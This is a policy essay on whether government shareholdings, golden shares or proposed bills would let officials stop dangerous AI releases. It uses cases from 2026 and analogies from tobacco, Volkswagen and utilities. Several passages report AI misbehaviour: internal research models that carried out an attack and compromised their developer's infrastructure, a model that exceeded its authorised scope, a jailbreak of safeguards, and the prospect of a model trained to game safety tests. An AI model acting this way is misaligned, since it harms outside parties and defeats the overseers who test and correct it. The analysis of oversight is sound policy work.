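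| National security agreement | No | No | No | No | Order, if the agreement covers them | No |
| OpenAI foundation's safety committee | Unclear | Unclear | Block | Order | Probably order | Releases only, for certain |

Restricting a model and pausing are the hardest decisions for a government to force with these rights, because most of them only let the holder block a company's actions. Apart from a board majority, OpenAI's committee comes closest to having this power, but no government can direct it.

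### An attack during an internal test

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how a right can fail to cover the decision that matters. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21 and published its findings five weeks later (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models that carried out the attack also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

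Neither a veto on releases nor the extended version of the draft safety veto would have applied. The extended version covers internal use "except to test its risks or develop safeguards", and OpenAI was testing its models' risks. Without that exception, officials would have to approve every test, which would slow down the work that reveals dangers.

Rules about how the company runs its tests would fit this case better. The charter could require the company to cut test systems off from the internet, tell the government's representative before reducing a model's safeguards, and stop a test automatically if a model gets out of the test system. Compliance would need to be checked, as with US Steel's investment schedule.

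A government would also have struggled to learn of the problem in time. The behaviour that led to the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A government representative who relied on executives for news could have learned only what the executives had noticed.

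Even with attentive executives, a quarterly meeting like the ones California negotiated may come too late. If meetings are 91 days apart and a warning appears at a random point between two of them, the chance that a meeting falls within the next *w* days is *w*/91. The chance of a meeting between the warning and an incident is about 66 percent if the warning appears 60 days ahead, and about 15 percent if it appears 14 days ahead. A duty to report every escape from a test environment within three days would be more useful than the meetings, and it wouldn't depend on an executive deciding the escape was important.

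The evidence was hard to assess. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour independently. A single government director would need at least as much help, and would need it during the tests.

### What a director would have seen of GPT-6.1 Astra

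In September 2026 OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A government veto would not have changed the outcome at that point, because the company had already withheld the model.

An outside director might not have seen much of this decision. If OpenAI's leaders accepted a recommendation from their safety staff to hold a model back, they could tell the board only that the product was late. The director could ask for the test results, but would first have to suspect that they were worth asking for.

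The director would be more useful when OpenAI proposed to release a corrected version. Having seen the original results, the director could ask whether the model had improved or the test had become easier. An official who received only the final report couldn't compare it with the earlier results.

If OpenAI's leaders had instead overruled their safety staff, the release could have looked routine to the board. A charter could require the company to send the board, in full, any safety recommendation that executives reject. The company could still avoid this rule by persuading staff to soften a recommendation before they write it down, so the director should also be able to speak to staff without executives present.

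### How the US government stopped two releases without a stake

In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, though it owned shares in neither company. Senior officials were still discussing how they might structure stakes in AI companies when they acted against Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 that cited national security and barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company disabled both models for all its customers that day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping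 US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig regards the directive as the first known use of export control powers of this kind (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*).

By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of one. The method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company had an interest in getting its models back, so its description of the evidence is not neutral.

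The following Monday, senior Anthropic officials met a Commerce under secretary, the national cyber director, and the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's group for testing AI models. On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune (2026)). Around the start of July it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the withdrawal on an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks that a product reaches people who shouldn't have it, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

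OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, including at meetings between Sam Altman and the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). On June 26, OpenAI gave only about 20 companies access to the model.

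OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the release to partners at the government's request and told the government which partners were taking part. Axios reports that the government approved the partners, which would be a stronger form of control than being told who they were. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, but called its cooperation the best route to a broad release within weeks. By July 8 the administration had lifted the restrictions after CAISI tested the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

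Both interventions were much faster than a minority shareholder could be. Anthropic withdrew its models within hours, less time than it takes to call a shareholders' meeting. The company had few ways to avoid the order, because the controls covered transfers within the United States as well as exports.

Export controls are poorly suited to safety decisions in other ways too. They restricted some of Anthropic's internal use, but by nationality, so an American engineer could presumably have kept using a model that a Canadian colleague could not. They did not let the department order better safeguards. And by June 12 hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, so even a short suspension was disruptive for its users.

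The government's ability to judge the evidence was also uncertain. Officials had earlier told CAISI to stop reviewing models while they set up a voluntary process under an executive order, according to Semafor, and then brought CAISI's director into the meeting with Anthropic. During the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, and they stayed to answer questions. That probably made the tests quicker and better informed, but it meant the testers relied partly on the company they were checking.

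### The best case for a stake

A shareholder with a board seat could get ongoing access to information and some influence before a crisis. CAISI can test only the models a company shows it, which normally happens when the company wants to release them. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only. A director could ask at every meeting which models staff were using internally, what those models could do and whether any had escaped their controls. Delaware law would support the director's request for the records.

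A seat would also give the government a chance to ask for changes early. Before a training run, a company can redesign its test systems or hire more security staff for a small fraction of the run's cost. Once customers depend on a model, officials may have to choose between leaving it alone and withdrawing it from everyone. If officials had heard earlier about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5, they might have accepted a narrower fix.

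The June cases only partly support this argument. Anthropic had spent weeks before Fable 5's launch testing its safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, and OpenAI had given the government a month of previews. Officials had substantial access to both models without the government owning a stake in either company. Access did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5, perhaps because the people who had tested the model did not send the directive. A government-appointed board member would have the same problem if the company's confidentiality rules kept them from talking to the Commerce Department.

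However, a company that changes its mind can end voluntary access but not a right written into its charter, which is the best reason to want a permanent right to information. The government doesn't need to own ordinary shares to have this right, and the Intel agreement shows that ordinary shares alone don't provide it.

*Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) compares ways for the US government to own parts of AI companies, asking which redistribute AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. The answers can be quite different. Kalash, for example, describes governments holding non-voting shares or warrants and paying the returns into a fund for AI. The public would get money, but the shares would give governments no say in any of the six safety-critical decisions.

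The Sanders bill would use a government stake both to share AI companies' wealth and to make them serve the public interest. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that this is an ineffective way to make companies serve the public interest, and proposes sharing the wealth through taxes instead. If that is right, the case for a stake has to rest on what it lets the government learn and do, because taxes could raise the money without it.

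### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's history suggests that a government seat on the board does not always bring problems to light. The German state of Lower Saxony held about 20 percent of the carmaker's votes, enough to block important shareholder resolutions, which needed more than 80 percent. It also chose two members of the supervisory board, one of whom was its premier. It held these rights while Volkswagen was selling diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution properly only during them. The company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

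Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen's cheating by measuring emissions on the road, and American regulators then investigated. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Lower Saxony's votes and board seats gave the state neither its own emissions measurements nor the power to withhold approval.

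The case shows that a government can hold a stake, a veto and board seats and still not discover what engineers are hiding. Lower Saxony's veto failed the coverage condition because it applied to shareholder resolutions and not to engine software. Its directors also had no independent test results to compare with the company's. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on a known safety test, and a director who saw only the scores couldn't tell that it had done so.

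The Volkswagen case is limited evidence against state directors. A German supervisory board is further from daily operations than an American board, and directors with their own engineers might have found the software. Regulators also missed it for about six years, and no one knows how Volkswagen would have behaved without a state shareholder. Even if Lower Saxony had known about the software, it might not have acted against a large local employer. That depends on what a government wants from its shares.

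### Bills that would let the government block models

Congress is considering more direct powers. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) says the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

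In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block unsafe releases and let companies challenge the decision in court (Reuters, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29. Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers its own draft bill, according to a Politico report relayed by Reuters (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

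A further bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down, and another, from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds detail on both.

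| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they could stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Development, deployment or internal use | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate negotiators' plan | The US government, details undecided | Release | When it considers the model unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | On a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
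| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A running system | After certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by direct prohibition | Release of superintelligence, and advanced development | Development could resume once a federal safety agency exists |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. The Act includes the time limits, reasons and right of appeal that the simple safety veto lacks. Anthropic's draft would instead require the department to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. That would protect companies better against a mistaken or political order, but it would slow the response to an incident.

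The FRONTIER Act has good coverage, since it includes training and internal use. It also gives the government a better chance of learning about a danger in time. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Developers would also have to report a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt.

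This duty could have brought OpenAI's problems to the government's attention before July. An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An agent that escapes a test environment may do far less damage than that. To issue an order, the Secretary would have had to find that the agents' early behaviour pointed to something much worse than the attack they eventually carried out.

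The verifier requirement might not cover smaller developers. It applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a well-funded laboratory with no products wouldn't qualify, however capable its models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the official in charge raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

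That official, a new under secretary of commerce, would also have to judge a great deal of evidence. They would license the verifiers, receive incident reports and write three sets of rules within 180 days. The LessWrong forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* questions whether the bill does enough to set up the office that would do this work. The task is also becoming harder. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that as models become more powerful, it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

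A company could also ignore an order. The fine is up to $10 million per violation per day, while Anthropic's half-year revenue averaged about $90 million a day. A large developer might find one such fine cheaper than losing its best model. But wilful violations would be crimes, and executives are less likely to risk prosecution than a fine.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was in a House committee, according to LegiScan's legislative tracker (*US HB9925*). Like the Sanders fund bill, the act lapses on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

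A law like the FRONTIER Act could also limit what the government may do as a shareholder. The Act would make emergency orders the only way for "any federal actor" to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft similarly prohibits any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. If the government used a golden share to veto a release because of such a risk, the company could argue that the veto was illegal. The government might reply that it was using a contractual right as an owner, but a court could easily reject that because a federal official would have signed the refusal. Congress would have to exempt the golden share expressly to keep both powers.

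## What a government wants as a shareholder

A government that owned part of an AI company might regulate it less strictly to protect its investment. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* describes such a government as "both shareholder and referee". The argument has four steps:

1. The government gains when the company grows.
2. Safety measures can slow that growth.
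3. The same government makes and enforces the safety rules.
4. It will therefore make weaker rules or enforce them less.

There is little direct evidence from AI, because the governments that regulate the leading developers mostly don't own shares in them. The best evidence comes from power plants, cigarette makers and large listed companies.

### What a delay would cost the owner

If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the company would lose $85.2 billion of its early 2026 valuation of $852 billion. A government with the 5 percent stake that Sam Altman reportedly proposed would lose $4.26 billion on paper, and one with the 50 percent stake in the Sanders bill would lose $42.6 billion. A government that held only a golden share without economic rights would lose nothing.

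A government with no shares would lose money too, because it taxes the company. If OpenAI paid the full federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the government would collect $21 for every $79 left to shareholders. An $85.2 billion fall in the value of future profits to shareholders would then reduce future tax revenue by about $22.6 billion, more than five times the loss on a 5 percent stake. Deductions would lower the real figure, but a small stake still adds fairly little to the financial interest the government already has.

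However, politicians can see a share price every day and boast about it. In June 2026 President Trump pointed to the government's Intel stake and said that he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. In July *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) put the stake's value at five times what the government had paid. At the late-2026 price of $62.54 a share, the full holding would be worth about $27 billion, roughly three times the $8.87 billion the government paid. If both figures are right, the government lost about $17 billion on paper within a few months, four times the loss in the OpenAI example.

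An owner also loses money if a model causes a disaster, which is a reason to be careful. Let *V* be the company's value, *s* the government's share of it, *d* the fraction of value lost through a delay, *l* the fraction lost in a disaster, and *H* the harm to the public. Suppose the release has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, which the delay would prevent. A government that counts both its shares and the public harm should prefer the delay if *p*(*H* + *slV*) > *sdV*, or

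*p* > *sdV* / (*H* + *slV*).

The table below assumes that a disaster would halve the company's value and do $1 trillion of harm to the public.

| Holder | Loss from the delay | Risk of disaster above which the delay is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Government with a golden share and no economic rights | None | Any risk |
| Government with 5 percent | $4.26 billion | 0.4 percent |
| Government with 50 percent | $42.6 billion | 3.5 percent |
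| Private investor who ignores harm to the public | 10 percent of the investment | 20 percent |

These figures leave out lost tax and the cost to customers of the delay, which would raise the thresholds for all three governments. Even so, the example shows why people can reasonably disagree about public ownership. Owning shares makes a government less cautious, but a government that takes public harm seriously is still much more cautious than a private investor. Public ownership may therefore improve the company's decisions while making the regulator's worse.

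### Whether safety measures lower the price

The 10 percent fall is only an illustration, and recent delays don't seem to have caused a lasting loss of value like that. Anthropic's value more than doubled between May and November 2026, although it had to withdraw Fable 5 in June. OpenAI sought money at a much higher valuation after pausing some training and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies might have been worth even more without the interruptions. But a government shareholder would probably lose little from a pause of a few weeks compared with a permanent limit on training, so the conflict of interest is likely to be worst for the most far-reaching measures.

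A government that owns a stake in only one AI company might regulate that company too little and its competitors too much. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, restricting Anthropic's models could increase the value of the government's investment. The Commerce Department restricted both companies in June, but if it had owned OpenAI shares then, Anthropic would have had good reason to question its motives.

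### Whether the owner is also the regulator

The US Commerce Department agreed to the Intel deal and has already restricted AI models. If it also received shares in AI companies, the same official would be responsible for both the investment and any order to withdraw a model.

The conflict hardly arises for foreign funds, whose governments don't regulate the American developers. Even within one government, ministries can want different things. Higashi, Khuong and colleagues (2011), in *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam*, found that the ministries of health, trade and finance all had key roles in writing tobacco law for a largely state-owned industry. When ministries disagree, it matters a great deal which one has the final say.

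### How regulators treat public facilities

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested whether American regulators are easier on public operators than on private ones. They expected public operators to break more rules, because their managers need political support to raise prices or spend more on compliance. They also expected regulators to punish public operators less, because a fine on a public agency takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and because the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can hardly threaten to put the Navy out of business.

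The data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Each utility served at least 10,000 people. The researchers controlled for factors such as facility size, past violations, state, and local poverty.

| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
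|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation in a year | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean-air violation | 1 percent less likely | No |
| Financial penalty for a clean-air violation | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
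| Formal action against a water utility | 3 percent less likely | No |

The evidence that public operators break more rules is fairly consistent, although the gap in each clean-air row is only about one percentage point. That gap was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that reports to the federal government. The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public operators is weaker, since only the difference in financial penalties is clear.

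In *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Earnhart and Jacobson offer a partial counterargument based on publicly owned sewage treatment plants. They suggest that forces beyond managers' control affect violations at these plants, and that non-financial motives may make public managers respond more strongly to enforcement.

Unlike a public water utility, OpenAI can raise its prices without asking a legislature, and if the government owned 5 percent of it, private investors would still bear most of any fine. With a fine of $100 million, the government would lose about $5 million through a 5 percent stake and $50 million through a 50 percent stake. At a wholly owned company, the fine would only move money from one public account to another. Fines therefore remain a real threat to a company in which the government holds a small stake.

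The political part of the theory applies more easily to AI. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of disputes with regulators and in court over its Tellico Dam, and then Congress exempted the dam from the law. A partly state-owned AI company might also turn to its allies in government if a regulator refused to approve a release. Large private companies already lobby for exemptions, but a government that shared in the profits would have an extra reason to grant them.

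### Governments that sell cigarettes

Tobacco is a better test of whether a government will restrict a profitable product made by a company it partly owns. Seventeen countries and Taiwan hold stakes in tobacco companies that together make more than half of the world's cigarettes, according to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025).

China and Thailand both have state-run tobacco companies. China's has a seat on the committee that sets tobacco control policy, and its employees routinely join the country's delegation to meetings about the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Thailand keeps its company off the equivalent committee. The Thai government raised cigarette taxes and required plain packaging and graphic warnings, and the company's sales fell by half between 2013 and 2022. Some of those sales may have gone to its main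 competitor, Philip Morris International. Still, the Thai case shows that a government can adopt rules that hurt its own company. Thai officials have also sat on the company's board, so excluding the company from policymaking may matter more than barring officials from its board.

Selling the shares doesn't solve the problem on its own. The Examination cites research that found cigarette consumption boomed in several former Soviet countries after governments privatised their tobacco monopolies without effective health laws.

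The Japanese government's stake in Japan Tobacco is the closest match to a minority stake in an AI company. The finance ministry owns about a third of the company and also sets cigarette taxes, with essentially no role for the health ministry. Cigarettes are cheaper in Japan than in almost any other rich country. *Survey Methods of the 2018 International Tobacco Control (ITC) Japan Survey* reports that by early 2020 Japan had adopted none of the policies in the WHO's tobacco control treaty at the highest level. It gives the government's shareholding as the likely reason but doesn't test that explanation.

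Oshio and Nakamura (2022), in *Trends and Determinants of Cigarette Tax Increases in Japan*, found a different motive, which was to keep up tax revenue. They tested revenue targets between 1.5 and 2.5 trillion yen and found that a target of 2 trillion yen, or about $18 billion, best explained when the ministry had raised cigarette taxes since 1985. When revenue was on course to fall below that level, the probability of a tax rise was about 47 percentage points higher. The ministry's dividends from Japan Tobacco came to only 70 to 100 billion yen a year, around 5 percent of the tax revenue or less.

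Oshio and Nakamura did not test whether the dividends also influenced policy. But *Conveying misinformation* reports that the government once had to own at least half of the company. The stake is now smaller, yet tax revenue has stayed near 2 trillion yen. As in the OpenAI example, the government's main financial interest seems to be tax rather than its shares.

The stake may matter more in areas other than tax. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* reports that Japan's finance ministry sent nobody to the first two negotiating sessions for the tobacco treaty, but had as many delegates as the health ministry by the sixth. In Bangladesh, senior civil servants sit on the board of the local British American Tobacco company. One person interviewed for *’A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’* said that when an official becomes a director, "the responsibility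 of developing that company falls on us". An official on an AI company's board could easily come to see the job the same way. We can't tell from the interviews how often this view of the job changed a policy.

### State-owned companies that pollute less

Research on listed companies gives a more favourable picture of state owners. *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021) studied companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. It generally counted a company as state-owned if a government controlled at least 25 percent of its votes. It measured environmental conduct with scores from 0 to 100 that compare each company with others in its industry.

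State-owned companies had better environmental scores and lower carbon dioxide emissions. Governments might have bought companies that were already cleaner, so the researchers also looked at what happened after events that made the environment a more urgent concern. State-owned companies improved after Japan's Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, especially utilities and companies in countries that relied more on nuclear power. They also improved after unusually hot weather and after a more left-wing government took office. These improvements make it more likely that governments influenced the companies they owned.

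Two other findings limit how far the study applies to AI. State ownership had no such effect when the owner was a sovereign wealth fund or a foreign government, and those are the main state investors in AI developers today. The effect was stronger in countries with weak environmental regulation. State owners may make up for missing rules, which would be encouraging for the United States, where there are few rules on AI. But governments that own polluting companies may also have chosen to keep the rules weak. Hsu and colleagues did not try to judge whether ownership or regulation works better.

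Their results don't contradict Konisky and Teodoro's, because a government can ask more of its companies than private owners would and still be slow to punish them when they break the law. Environmental scores also don't capture deliberate deception, such as the emissions cheating at Volkswagen, which had a state shareholder at the time.

### Jobs, favours, speech and personal power

What governments want from companies often has little to do with profit or safety. R Street, a free-market think tank, gives the aircraft maker Airbus as an example. When production problems delayed its A380 airliner by more than two years, the leaders of France and Germany negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. The company's chief executive called the political interference "a poison". The US government's threat to veto the Granite City shutdown was also about jobs.

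A government's concern for jobs could affect AI safety in either direction. The government might push a company to release a model quickly so that a new data centre has customers. It might also hold back a harmless model that could replace office workers while approving a dangerous one that threatens no jobs.

R Street also describes how France spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent. The extra shares let France defeat a resolution that would have kept one vote per share, which secured double votes for long-term shareholders like itself. R Street concludes that minority ownership combined with political influence is a powerful form of control "regardless of the equity percentage". That goes too far, because France won the vote by buying more shares, and shareholders don't normally vote on model releases. R Street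 also chose cases that support its argument, although it admits that Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing.

Favours are harder to detect than job disputes. American Action Forum's *AI* warns that businesses might choose an AI supplier for its White House connections rather than its quality. It also predicts that companies will use a government director to argue for rules that keep out new competitors. Such a rule could look like a safety measure, and might be one. For example, a testing requirement that only the largest companies can afford could reduce risk while protecting the government's investment.

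David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is most worried about speech. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks thinks government-controlled AI could "rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity" and watch Americans on a huge scale. His warning applies mainly to a government that can control a company's decisions, so it is a strong argument against giving officials a veto with no stated grounds, but a weaker one against a 5 percent stake on Intel's terms.

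A stake can also increase one official's personal power, as the US Steel charter did when it gave consent rights to Trump by name. But a stake doesn't explain Trump's views on AI. In September 2026, when the government owned no part of OpenAI or Anthropic, he vowed never to "stifle" the technology while leading AI executives were urging caution, according to the Associated Press. A stake would add a financial reason to favor fast growth, even for a president who didn't already want it.

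### The case for public ownership, and an alternative

Wilkins and Tucker, like Bernie Sanders, want the public to have a say in what AI companies do. They see ownership mainly as a question of democracy, because a handful of companies are changing work and public debate. They criticise the Trump administration for buying stakes with little or no public discussion, but they think public ownership itself can be valuable. They point out that many European and Asian governments hold shares in major companies.

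The loss calculation partly supports them, because a public owner who counts the harm to everyone will accept less risk than a private investor. But Sanders also promises that the public will benefit as the fund grows. His office values the fund at $7 trillion, so a 10 percent fall across the industry would cost it $700 billion, or about $2,000 for every American. A president who proposed an industry-wide pause would have to defend that loss to voters who expected payments from the fund.

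Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's goals but prefer other ways to reach them. They warn that ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations that limit its companies' growth. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to government ownership because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they give up. They also cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener. They say the country's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. Norway also taxes oil production heavily and owns oil fields directly, so the fund's shares may not be the main cause.

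A tax on data centres' energy use, which Sanders and Schneier prefer, would avoid political interference through shares, but it wouldn't remove the government's financial interest. Japan's revenue target for cigarettes shows that a government can come to depend on a tax too.

They want public institutions to build AI models that private companies would have to compete with, which would influence how those companies behave. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model built by public servants and university researchers on public supercomputers. They say it far surpasses the leading commercial models in transparency and compliance with EU rules, though it can't seriously compete with them on performance. A public model could show customers what to expect from a responsible developer, but it wouldn't give the government any power to stop a dangerous private release. If public models became powerful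 enough to be dangerous, the government would have to regulate its own laboratory, which is close to the situation Konisky and Teodoro studied.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

Kalash recommends holding the government's AI shares in a fund separate from the regulator, and tobacco research supports this. In *State-ownership of tobacco industry*, Hogg, Hill and Collin (2016) reviewed the literature on state tobacco companies and recommended laws that separate tobacco control from oversight of the company, which they consider a desirable alternative to privatisation. In the United States, this separation would mean keeping AI shares out of the Commerce Department. The commission in the Sanders bill would do that, but the president could still put pressure on the department.

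Non-voting shares would prevent officials from using votes to steer a company, which answers part of R Street's objection. But a government with 5 percent of OpenAI in non-voting shares would lose the same $4.26 billion from a delay, so it would still have a financial reason to regulate less. It would also lack the votes that could have made the company more careful.

**A public purpose for the company itself.** Hogg and colleagues also suggest giving state tobacco companies the goal of reducing smoking. The Examination compares this idea with the state alcohol monopolies in Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, which limit the number of shops and their opening hours and ban promotions. Alcohol consumption in these countries is well below the European Union average. But unlike a monopoly, an AI company usually can't sell less without losing customers to competitors. A government that made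 only one developer more cautious might send that developer's customers to the others.

A golden share that carries a veto but no economic rights most directly removes the government's financial conflict of interest. An independent body could hold the share instead of a president or minister, to limit political pressure as well. Its members could serve long, overlapping terms, own no AI shares, and publish their reasons for each decision. A president might still appoint loyal members or leave seats empty. The body could also become too cautious, since people would blame it for a disaster but rarely thank it for approving a useful model. Deadlines and a right of appeal would give the company some protection against that.

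## How commercial partners strengthen or weaken government rights

A government's veto or board seat binds an AI company, but the company depends on commercial partners to train and sell its models. Cloud providers rent it computing power, resell its models, help finance it and own some of its shares. If these partners oppose a government decision, they can make it expensive for the company to comply, or help its staff continue the work elsewhere. If they support the decision, they can pressure the company faster than a court could.

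### What the contracts give a partner

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports what FTC staff found. The staff blacked out many details to protect trade secrets and often did not name the partnership a term came from, so the table below shows types of rights rather than any one company's contract.

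| Partner's position | What the FTC's staff found | Possible effect on a government's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of computing power | Large discounts; Microsoft also built a supercomputer only for OpenAI | The partner could slow the company's next model |
| Spending commitments | Developers promised their partners billions of dollars of cloud spending | The bill keeps running during a pause |
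| Licences | Several partnerships gave the partner access to core model technology, in some cases with a right to sell it | The partner may have a model that the company has agreed to withhold |
| Equity and revenue shares | Partners gained when the developers' value and sales rose | The partner loses money from a delay |
| Exclusivity and parity | At least one developer could not release a new model alone before launching it on its partner's cloud | A limited, cautious release becomes harder |
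| Consultation | At least one partner got advance notice of important decisions | The partner may hear of a decision before the government does |
| Staff exchanges | At least one partnership placed employees in the other company's teams | The partner knows whom to hire and how they work |

By late 2024 Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. Much of this money was due to return to the investors as payment for cloud services, an arrangement the FTC's staff call "circular spending". One provider noted that it ran little risk, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

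A parity clause could get in the way of a compromise. Suppose a government would accept a risky model if the company offered it only through its own interface, where company staff could watch for misuse. The clause would entitle the partner's cloud customers to the same model, so the company would have to choose between a wider release and none at all, unless the partner agreed to wait.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when the report came out, warned that these partnerships can create lock-in. A developer that has adapted its software to one supplier's chips needs time to move to another's, so even a supplier without a vote in the company can hurt the developer by delaying the next delivery.

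### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Microsoft received about 27 percent of OpenAI's operating company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, which made it easier for OpenAI to use other suppliers, but extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. They have renegotiated several times, and these terms could change again.

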